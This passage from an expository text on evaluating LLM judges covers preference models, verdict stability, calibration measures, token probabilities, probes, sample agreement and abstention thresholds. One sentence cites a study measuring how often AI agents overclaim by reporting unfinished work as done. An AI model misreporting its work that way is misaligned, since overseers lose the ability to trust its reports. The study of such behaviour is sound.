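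The model also predicts choices that nobody has tested. If the judge chooses lying over changing the subject in 76% of runs, and changing the subject over telling the truth in 76%, it should choose lying over telling the truth in about 92%. If it chose telling the truth more often than lying, no single set of average utilities could explain its choices.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) fits Thurstone's model to language models' choices between outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It interprets a good fit as evidence that a language model has coherent preferences. The strength of that evidence depends on how the experimenter measures the fit. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) repeated each choice at temperature 1 and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the more common choice. This measure treats a 51–49 split the same as a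 99–1 split, so it can support the claim that the choices form a ranking, but it doesn't test whether Thurstone's account of the noise is right.

A weak preference can also be hard to distinguish from no preference. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and calculates a decisiveness score. A model with consistent, stable preferences should score 1, and one that is ambivalent on average should score 0. But a model that answered at random would also produce even splits, so a low score could reflect either ambivalence or random answering.

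For a judge that answers without reasoning, raising the temperature would shrink the measured difference in utility between options, even though the underlying model had not changed. The order of the options would stay the same, so the ranking is better evidence of what the model favours than the size of the gaps.

The human data fit Thurstone's account fairly well. Boerstler and colleagues used a similar model to estimate how much priority each person gave to each patient. On the contested pairs, people were more consistent when their estimated priorities for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the repeated choices were also used to estimate the priorities. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model will tend to estimate similar priorities for both.

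Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that some people were indifferent between the patients, and so could choose differently each time while applying the same principles. But they found signs that people's principles changed too. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session, and the models for two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of predicted choices, compared with 88.6% for a simulated person who always followed one fixed set of rules. This comparison can't settle whether people's principles changed, because the simulated person never made random errors, and a real person with fixed principles who sometimes did would also fall below 88.6%.

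### No settled view

The other explanation is that the judge has no prior preference for the question to measure, and its answer depends on how someone asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise this possibility for surveys that test which culture's values a model shares. They note that such surveys assume the result is a stable property of the model and not a by-product of the survey's design. The surveys also assume that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. The paper tests both assumptions and concludes that current survey methods have significant limitations.

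A judge with no settled view could still return the same verdict every time it receives exactly the same text. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) makes the more modest claim that repetition can establish a reliable response tendency. To tell whether a judge has a stable preference with some noise or no settled view, an experimenter has to change something that shouldn't matter. If the preference is stable, the split of verdicts should stay roughly the same. If there is no settled view, the split should often move by more than the sampling noise, perhaps in a consistent direction.

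In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, changing a post's viewpoint altered verdicts far more often than repetition did, which seems to support the second explanation. However, the rewritten posts also dropped the forum's language. The first-person version ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of asking whether the narrator was "the asshole". People can behave like assholes without being at fault for a conflict, so some of the new verdicts may be correct answers to a different question.

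The edits meant to influence the judge are even harder to interpret. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the post ended with him claiming he had done nothing wrong, rather than with a question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. They may have reacted to a superficial cue, but his confidence is also some evidence of how he treats her.

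Changes to the instructions are better evidence, because they leave the story unchanged. On 100 unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Both are well above the 3% to 9% that changed on repetition, but the samples differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the 100 posts so that four verdicts were equally common in GPT-4.1's first run, which gave unstable verdicts more weight than they had in the full set. Repeating the original instructions on the same 100 posts would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

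The overall frequencies also changed, which sampling noise alone would not explain. Across a larger sample of original and edited posts, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they gave their verdict first, but in 9.2% when they had no instructions to judge. Another model had to infer the verdicts from the free-form replies, and people who did the same task agreed on only 66% of a sample. A model that gives advice without assigning blame also doesn't contradict its earlier verdict, because it is answering a less specific request.

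Scherrer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this dispute because they repeated each form of a question and also compared answers across forms. GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and two other models were fairly consistent across forms and agreed closely with one another in the ambiguous scenarios. This suggests that they had settled leanings, although similar training could explain why the leanings matched. The three small OpenAI models answered each form steadily, but their answers depended on the form, so repeating only one form would have made their views look much more settled than they were.

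The same design would work for the daughter's lie. An experimenter could describe it in ten equivalent ways and run the judge 50 times on each description. If the judge found the lie acceptable in about 61% of runs under every description, a weak but stable preference would be a good explanation. If it did so in nearly every run under six descriptions and almost never under the other four, the average would be about the same but would not describe the judge's response to any of the ten.

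## Do token probabilities show how confident a judge should be?

If a judge reasons before it gives its verdict, the probability of the verdict word is a very poor guide to how confident anyone should be in that verdict. The probability is more informative when the judge answers straight away, though it can still be far too high. Token probabilities are attractive because some services return them with a single reply, whereas finding out how a judge's verdicts split on one case can take 50 runs.

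### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if a fraction c of the verdicts it gives with confidence c are right. In this invented example, a judge marks 100 arithmetic solutions as right or wrong and gives a confidence for each verdict.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 80% | 0.19 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of judgments that are correct against the judge's confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, so the judge is overconfident.

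Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. The experimenter sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

In the example, the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.125. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on how the experimenter draws the bins, and that a predictor can push it towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The judge in the example is right 73% of the time, so a confidence of 0.73 on every verdict would give an ECE of zero without helping anyone decide which verdicts to check.

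Confidence scores rank verdicts well if they tend to be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong), reflects both calibration and ranking. The next table compares three ways to attach confidence to the same 100 verdicts.

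| Confidence attached to the verdicts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99, as above | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| 0.73 for every verdict | 0 | 0.50 | 0.197 |
| 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, corrected to match the accuracy | 0 | 0.60 | 0.191 |

The correction in the last row repairs the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.60, because the verdicts stay in the same order. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, proves more generally that a strictly increasing transformation of a judge's scores can't change which answer comes first. When Landesberg recalibrated GPT-5's scores this way, their agreement with the reference labels about which of two answers was better barely changed, from 66.3% to 66.5%.

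Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration for deployed systems, but which is more useful depends on the decision. If a company has people check 50 verdicts a day, it only needs the verdicts ranked by confidence to pick the 50 least certain. If it wants to act automatically on every verdict that is at least 95% likely to be right, the probabilities have to be accurate.

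Developers rarely publish figures for either purpose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who wants to know how well a judge is calibrated therefore has to test it against known answers or, for cases like the daughter's lie, against what most informed people think.

### Reading a confidence from the verdict word

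Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore add up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict and divide by the total for both. With q(v) for the probability of token v,

confidence in yes = Σ_{v ∈ YES} q(v) / (Σ_{v ∈ YES} q(v) + Σ_{v ∈ NO} q(v))

Suppose the judge must say whether the daughter's conduct is acceptable. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.18 and "no" 0.02. The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as the first word of an explanation. Counting only the yes and no tokens, the confidence in yes is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

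The division hides how much probability the verdict tokens have in total. If the four probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the result would still be 0.75, even though the judge would almost never answer yes or no. It is therefore worth checking that these tokens together have most of the probability.

Confidences read in this way are comparable only at the same temperature, since lowering it usually makes them more extreme.

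For a judge that answers without reasoning, this calculation gives the verdict probability from a single reply. Without it, estimating that probability would take many runs.

### When the judge reasons first

When a judge writes a chain of thought r before its verdict, the token probabilities from a single run give only P(y | x, r), the probability of verdict y on case x given that particular chain. The overall probability of y is the sum of P(r | x) × P(y | x, r) over every chain of thought the judge might write.

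Suppose the judge has ten equally likely ways to reason about the daughter. Six end with a probability of 0.99 for "acceptable" and four with a probability of 0.01. The verdict probability of "acceptable" is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

Any single run, however, ends with a probability of 0.99 for one of the two verdicts. Someone who sees only that run would conclude that the judge is almost certain, even though a second run has a 48% chance of returning the opposite verdict.

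Averaging the probability of "acceptable" over many runs does give the right answer in the end, but it is hardly more efficient than counting the verdicts. With p for the verdict probability and P_r for the probability of "acceptable" after reasoning r, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E_r[P_r(1 − P_r)] + Var_r(P_r)

In the example, the variance of a single verdict is 0.2404, of which 0.0099 comes from drawing the last word at random and 0.2305 from the choice of reasoning. Reading the token probability removes only the first part, because the reasoning still varies from run to run. Reading the probabilities in 100 runs is therefore about as precise as counting the verdicts in 104.

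Real judges can be even more extreme than this example. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges factual claims with evidence that fact-checkers had collected, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu wanted to know why judges often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting", and whether the token probabilities would show that "conflicting" had been a close second.

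Token probabilities did not show how confident the judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, should have been. The judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict, and across 279 replies the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. On 57 claims labelled "conflicting", the judge chose a side, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of those replies. Xu explains that the reasoning had already determined the verdict, so the final word only copied it.

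These probabilities are also badly calibrated if the dataset's labels are right. By those labels, at least 57 of the 279 verdicts were wrong, so verdicts with a probability of practically 1 were correct at most 80% of the time. But the labels may be wrong, because when two reviewers independently checked 20 of the claims, there was no claim that both thought should count as conflicting. Whether or not the labels are right, the token probabilities vary too little to help tell these verdicts apart.

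Xu had first asked for a single letter. The competing tokens were mostly punctuation and word fragments, and each of the other verdict letters had a probability below one in 20 billion.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two replies and used its probabilities as labels for training a preference model. When the model reasoned first, the labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and getting more moderate ones would have meant sampling several chains of thought for each comparison. Instead, they clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a label of 0.99 became 0.6. Training on the clamped labels worked better than training on the original ones. But the clamped labels may not distinguish a clear case from a nearly even one, because both can end up at 0.6.

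The verdict-token probability doesn't always collapse this far. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the standard deviation of judges' token distributions, with the verdicts rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, writing a brief explanation before the verdict reduced the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215. A weak judge's token probability can therefore contain some information even after reasoning, but it describes only one chain of thought.

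### What the probabilities add for scores and comparisons

Token probabilities can make a judge's scores more useful even if nobody treats them as a measure of confidence. Suppose a judge scores the daughter's lie from 1 to 9, with a probability of 0.45 for a 7, 0.30 for a 5 and 0.25 for a 3. Greedy decoding returns the mode, 7, but the mean is 5.4. Suppose the judge also scores changing the subject, with a probability of 0.55 for a 7 and 0.45 for an 8. The mode is again 7, but the mean is 7.45. The two options tie if we compare modes, but changing the subject scores higher if we compare means.

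Wang and colleagues compared the mean and the mode using four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, though these reuse the same judges and cases, so they are far from independent. A good explanation for the result is that the mean can often pick a winner when the modes are tied. When GPT-4o scored answers without reasoning, the modes were tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean favoured the better answer in 72% of those ties. For Llama 3.1 8B, the modes were tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was right in 69% of those ties. On pairs where the mode picked a winner, the two methods were about equally accurate.

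The probabilities also help when the judge's preference depends on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Counting the two verdicts produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, so A wins. When Llama 3.1 8B could prefer either answer or declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

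Asking the judge to reason first often made the mean less accurate. In the formats where the judge gave each answer a score, the version without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. The effect was mostly confined to small judges. When judges scored answers one at a time, dropping the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy on RewardBench by 6.6 to 10.6 percentage points for the three small models, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o.

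Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning can harm a judge by collapsing the spread of its distribution. Their experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself worsens judgments, because the judge wrote only one chain of thought per prompt, with greedy decoding. They compared the whole distribution of a judge that answers directly with a distribution based on just one of the chains of thought a reasoning judge could have written. A fairer comparison would average the scores over many sampled chains, which they say they didn't test. Reasoning also helped in most cases where the judge simply named the better answer. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained to evaluate text, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

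Most of these results measure how often the judge ranks the better answer first. The mean also had a lower squared error than the mode (0.097 compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench), but any method that can represent slight preferences has an advantage here, because the mode can represent only a tie or a completely certain win.

### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

If a judge answers without reasoning, its token probabilities show how likely it is to give each verdict, but it may be very likely to repeat a wrong verdict. Landesberg tested this on 490 pairs of answers. In one version, the judge replied with only a letter, A or B, and Landesberg read the probability of A from the tokens. In another, the judge stated the probability that A was better as a number. The table shows the average probability of A in each range and how often A was the better answer according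 to the reference labels.

| Range | Token probability: average | Token probability: A better | Stated probability: average | Stated probability: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the token probability of A was about 0.98, A was the better answer only 61% of the time. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated probabilities.

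Landesberg gave all five ranges equal weight regardless of how many pairs each contained, so these averages are not ECEs. Weighting the ranges by their number of pairs would probably make the token probabilities look worse, because most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37. The ECE of the stated probabilities couldn't exceed 0.23, the largest gap in any of their ranges.

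Stated probabilities also seem to have ranked the pairs better than token probabilities did. The share of pairs in which A was better rose with the stated probability, apart from one small dip. It did not rise steadily with the token probability, although the middle ranges may contain too few pairs for their percentages to be reliable.

The two versions used different prompts, and this alone can affect which kind of confidence looks better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this with five open-weight models on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token-based confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also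 asked the model for its confidence.

Changing the prompt also changed how well token-based confidence ranked the answers. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, moving from below to above the 0.702 of stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt changed which method had the better ECE, by more than chance would explain. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but the result is a reason not to generalize from Landesberg's comparison of the two methods.

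One part of the experiment was closer to judging, because Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model state only the probability that it was correct. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It also changed with how a correct answer was written.

Good calibration on clear cases doesn't guarantee useful confidence on difficult ones. Xu also tested a panel of three judges that reported a confidence with each verdict. On claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, the panel's expected calibration error was only 0.07. Its average confidence was 0.93 when it correctly chose a side and 0.90 when it wrongly chose one despite conflicting evidence. For example, it called the claim that face masks cause hypoxia refuted, with a confidence of 0.96. The evidence refuted this claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with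 lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A confidence threshold high enough to catch most errors of this kind would also have rejected many correct verdicts.

Poorly calibrated confidence statements can still be useful for ranking prompts. Landesberg had a judge give a 95% confidence interval with each score, and only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score. But the intervals tended to be wider on prompts where a better judge would have helped most. When a stronger judge could review a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, compared with 5% for choosing those with the smallest gap between the two best scores.

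A judge's stated probability is sampled text, so it may be 0.7 in one run and 0.9 in the next. If the number follows a chain of thought, it reflects only one of the arguments the judge could have generated. In the example with ten ways to reason about the daughter, the stated probability for "acceptable" could be high in six and low in four.

### Probes on internal activations

The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, contain more information than the verdict word. A small statistical model called a probe can be trained to predict from these activations whether the verdict or answer is correct. The training requires cases with known answers, so the probe learns to estimate the chance of being right, whereas the model's output layer estimates which word comes next.

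Gulati and Wunder had three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, and then judge their own solutions. They compared the normalised yes/no probability with a probe that read the model's activations at the point where the verdict begins. They used each method to choose the 5% of solutions that a person should review. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the probe found more of the wrong solutions than the probability did, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4).

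The practical benefit of using a probe instead of the token probability can be modest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are wrong and a person can review 50 solutions. If the reviewer chooses those 50 by token probability and finds 20 errors, 80 errors remain among the other 950 solutions (8.4%). If the reviewer chooses them with a probe and finds 27 errors, 73 remain (7.7%).

AUROC can miss differences at a particular review budget because it summarizes a score's performance across all possible budgets. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, Gulati and Wunder couldn't establish that the probe had a better AUROC than the token probability, but at a 5% budget the share of errors found by the probe was 9.3 percentage points higher. A company with a fixed number of reviewers should therefore compare methods at its own budget.

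The probes also did worse when Gulati and Wunder trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. The precision of the model's weights and the limit on its reply length changed along with the dataset, so the mathematics problems may not be the only cause. It is also unclear what the probes detect, because a solution's correctness and the model's belief in it usually coincide in the training data, and a probe could have learned to track either one.

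Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested probes on judges that reason before giving a verdict. They trained each probe on the judge's activations at the last token, using cases from a collection called PPE, and tested it on other PPE cases and on two datasets not used in training. For two of the judges, the table compares the ECE of the judge's stated confidence with that of the probe, where lower is better.

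| Test cases | Llama 70B: stated | Llama 70B: probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Qwen 32B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, verifiable answers | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probes were much better calibrated on PPE and somewhat better on JudgeBench, but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the last result to RewardBench being easier. On easy cases, a judge that always reports near-certainty looks well calibrated because it is nearly always right, while a probe trained on harder cases gives confidences that are too low. An ECE measured on one set of cases is therefore weak evidence of calibration on another, whichever method produces the confidence.

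The judges in this experiment had to express their uncertainty before the verdict, so the probes may have picked up some of it from the judges' words. The probes also used activations from a single run, which may not reflect whether another chain of thought would have led to the opposite verdict.

### Limited access

Many users can't get the numbers these methods require. Probes require the model's activations, which in practice means running an open-weight model. Token probabilities require a service that returns them, and some services return only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. If a verdict isn't on that list, the user knows only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's.

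Switching to a service that returns token probabilities can change the judge. Xu ran the main tests of gpt-oss-120b on a service that didn't return them, so Xu took the token measurements on another service, using the same model name and identical prompts. Although both runs used greedy decoding, the two services returned different verdicts on 22% of the 279 claims. On those claims, a token probability from the second service would have described a verdict that the first service didn't give. Without token probabilities or activations, a user can still ask the judge for a probability, or run it several times and measure how often its verdicts agree.

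## Does agreement across samples give a trustworthy confidence?

Agreement across samples shows how consistently a judge gives a verdict, not how likely the verdict is to be right. Agreement becomes a usable confidence only after someone has checked it against known answers or human labels.

### What the share of agreeing runs estimates

If nine of ten runs find the daughter's lie acceptable, the sample agreement is 0.9. This estimates the verdict probability, the chance that one more run would also return "acceptable". With more runs, the estimate gets closer to the verdict probability, whether or not the verdict is right.

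Ten runs give only a rough estimate. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the verdict probability p at which nine or more agreeing votes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the p at which nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.56

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.997

The next table gives the intervals for other votes.

| Votes for the verdict | Agreement | 95% interval for the verdict probability |
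|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.997 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1 |

A 6–4 split doesn't establish which verdict is more probable. A unanimous vote of ten could come from a judge that gives the opposite verdict 30% of the time. With only a few runs, the flip rate tends to be too low in close cases, so agreement, which is 100% minus the flip rate, tends to be too high.

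Averages over many cases are much more precise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* repeated 774 requests eight times each and found a mean agreement of 0.977. When the study randomly picked one of the eight verdicts for each request, every main percentage moved by less than one point. Sampling noise therefore can't explain its findings about how agents report unfinished work, but an error that the judge repeats every time could.

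### When agreement is calibrated

Agreement is calibrated if, among cases with agreement c, the most common verdict is right in a fraction c of them. Sampling does not guarantee this. In the following invented example, a judge has voted ten times on each of 200 cases with known answers.

| Agreement | Cases | Most common verdict right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 0.20 |
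| 0.8 | 50 | 33 | 66% | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.10 |

The judge's unanimous verdicts are correct only 80% of the time. Agreement is still somewhat useful for ranking verdicts, since the share that are correct rises with agreement (AUROC 0.63). But 24 of the judge's 56 errors are unanimous, so someone who reviewed only the split votes would miss them.

Agreement can also understate how likely a verdict is to be right. Suppose another judge is right in 70% of its runs on every case, and its errors are random. Over many runs, its agreement settles near 0.70, but its most common verdict is almost always right. Errors that a judge repeats across runs have the opposite effect and make agreement too high as a confidence. A real judge probably makes both kinds of error, so there's no general rule for whether to adjust its agreement up or down.

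### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors in factual question answering. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this also holds for judges, a larger share of a better judge's remaining errors will be unanimous.

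Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are. It separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing. This second result follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors on which all the samples agreed, leaving no disagreement to measure. It is therefore less informative than the finding about model size.

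A second model can detect some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap would probably be greater between judges that answer yes or no, because two judges that are both wrong must then give the same verdict, while a factual question has many possible wrong answers.

### Repeated samples from one judge

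Radharapu and colleagues, whose probes the previous section described, also tested plain resampling. They ran each judge ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and treated the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the judge's confidence. For four of their eight judges, the table compares the expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of this measure with that of the judge's stated confidence.

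| Test cases | Llama Scout: agreement / stated | Llama 70B: agreement / stated | Qwen 32B: agreement / stated | GPT-OSS 20B: agreement / stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, verifiable answers | 0.294 / 0.160 | 0.202 / 0.131 | 0.137 / 0.108 | 0.103 / 0.152 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.325 / 0.089 | 0.223 / 0.121 | 0.065 / 0.194 | 0.193 / 0.223 |
| JudgeBench | 0.284 / 0.131 | 0.224 / 0.145 | 0.198 / 0.107 | 0.100 / 0.127 |
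| RewardBench | 0.200 / 0.067 | 0.041 / 0.045 | 0.035 / 0.027 | 0.028 / 0.019 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and test set. This is a poor result for a method that costs ten times as much, especially since Radharapu and colleagues chose the best-performing settings after trying 5 to 30 runs and temperatures from 0 to 1.5.

Agreement tended to be too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen and GPT-OSS judges. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the model family, but they used a different verdict format for each family. The Llama judges named the better answer, the Qwen judges scored both answers, and the GPT-OSS judge chose from a five-step scale that included a tie. Li and colleagues found that separate scores usually produce less repeatable winners than direct comparisons, so the format may explain some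 of the difference. A company that changes its verdict format should therefore recheck its judge's calibration.

Besides improving calibration, resampling could help rank verdicts by how likely they are to be correct, but there is less evidence on this for judges. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had Mistral 7B write 20 chains of thought for each comparison and averaged the probability of the verdict over them. This average should be close to the share of agreeing runs. Measured against human preferences, its AUROC was 0.53 on AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) and 0.64 on TL;DR (summaries), and its ECE was almost 0.3 on both. Mistral 7B is a small, old model, so a current judge might do better, but these results give little reason to trust agreement without testing it.

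### Agreement across prompts and models

Agreement seems more useful when the runs differ by more than random sampling. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another (for example, whether an infection directly causes a positive test) and compared the answers with six published causal graphs. One measure of agreement was the share of five prompt styles that led a model to the same answer. Another was the share of models that gave the same answer to one prompt. Neither involved repeating an identical prompt.

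| Source of confidence | Models of 4–14B: ECE | Models of 4–14B: AUROC | Models of 31–72B: ECE | Models of 31–72B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts | 0.038 | 0.661 | 0.016 | 0.772 |
| Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.692 | 0.024 | 0.704 |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.611 | 0.217 | 0.582 |
| Stated confidence | 0.229 | 0.358 | 0.205 | 0.448 |

Both kinds of agreement had better average calibration and ranking than the other two methods. But these ECEs aren't comparable with the ones from Radharapu and colleagues, because Kumar and colleagues squared the gap in each bin before averaging. A squared-gap ECE of 0.016 could correspond to an ordinary ECE of up to 0.13.

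None of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the lowest corrected p-value was 0.1875. This is weak evidence against agreement, because the result would not have been significant even if agreement had won on every graph. With only six graphs, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2/2⁶ = 0.031, and multiplying by the six pairs of methods gives 0.1875.

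The predicted causal links show why good ranking is not enough. For the larger models, Kumar and colleagues kept only the links that at least four of the five prompts supported. This removed 44.7% of the predicted links and raised the share that appeared in the published graphs from 25.0% to 33.1%, which is still far below the links' agreement of at least 0.8. The overall calibration can look much better because most pairs of variables have no direct link, so most of the verdicts are "no", and those are usually right. Some of the apparent errors may reflect choices made in drawing the graphs.

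Kumar and colleagues conclude that agreement measures stability and isn't a calibrated probability of being right. Their conclusion applies at least as much to repeats of an identical prompt, because these can't show that a verdict depends on the wording.

### Correcting agreement with human labels

Labelled cases let us replace each level of agreement with the share of verdicts at that level that were right. In the invented example with 200 cases, a unanimous vote would get a confidence of 0.80, a vote of 8 to 2 would get 0.66, and a vote of 6 to 4 would get 0.50. With more levels of agreement, we would usually fit a curve that never falls as agreement rises. We should test the fit on labelled cases that weren't used to make it.

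The corrected values have their own sampling error. If 96 of 120 unanimous verdicts were right, the 95% interval for the true share of correct verdicts is about 0.72 to 0.87. More runs per case would not narrow it, because its width depends on the number of labelled cases.

The correction leaves the ranking unchanged. If a company needs 90% accuracy, no agreement threshold will achieve it with this judge, because even the unanimous verdicts are less than 90% accurate.

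When people supply the labels, as with the daughter's lie, a confidence of 0.80 would mean that in 80% of similar cases, the judge's verdict agreed with most of the people asked.

### Abstaining when the confidence is too low

A user may not need a probability for each case, only a judge that abstains unless it is likely to be right. Jung and colleagues developed a method that sets the confidence threshold for answering with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.

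Jung and colleagues first compute a confidence for every case, using what they call simulated annotators. They collect a few preferences from each of several people, typically five from each of five people. For each person, they put that person's preferences into the prompt as examples, and the judge predicts which of two answers the person would prefer. They then average each answer's probability across the people and take the larger average as the confidence.

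With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this reduced the ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval and from 0.196 to 0.039 on TL;DR, compared with the token probability from a single prompt. It's less clear that simulating people caused the improvement. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the ECE still fell to 0.113 and 0.079, so about three quarters or more of the improvement didn't require real human preferences in the prompt. Much of the benefit may come from averaging over different prompts.

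The next step requires a calibration set of cases that people have labelled. Jung and colleagues used 500 in their main experiments. For each possible threshold λ, they count the n cases with a confidence of at least λ and the k of those on which the judge disagrees with most people. The observed error rate k/n could be low by luck, so they compute an upper bound:

R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

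Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n cases if each has probability R of being wrong. The bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is still at least δ.

They start with a strict threshold and lower it step by step as long as the bound stays at or below α. The next table uses invented figures, with α and δ both set to 0.10.

| Threshold | Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
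|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |

The method would choose a threshold of 0.85. At 0.75, the observed error rate is still under 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. The first threshold on the list must also accept at least 22 cases, because with fewer, the bound on the error rate stays above 10% even if there are no errors.

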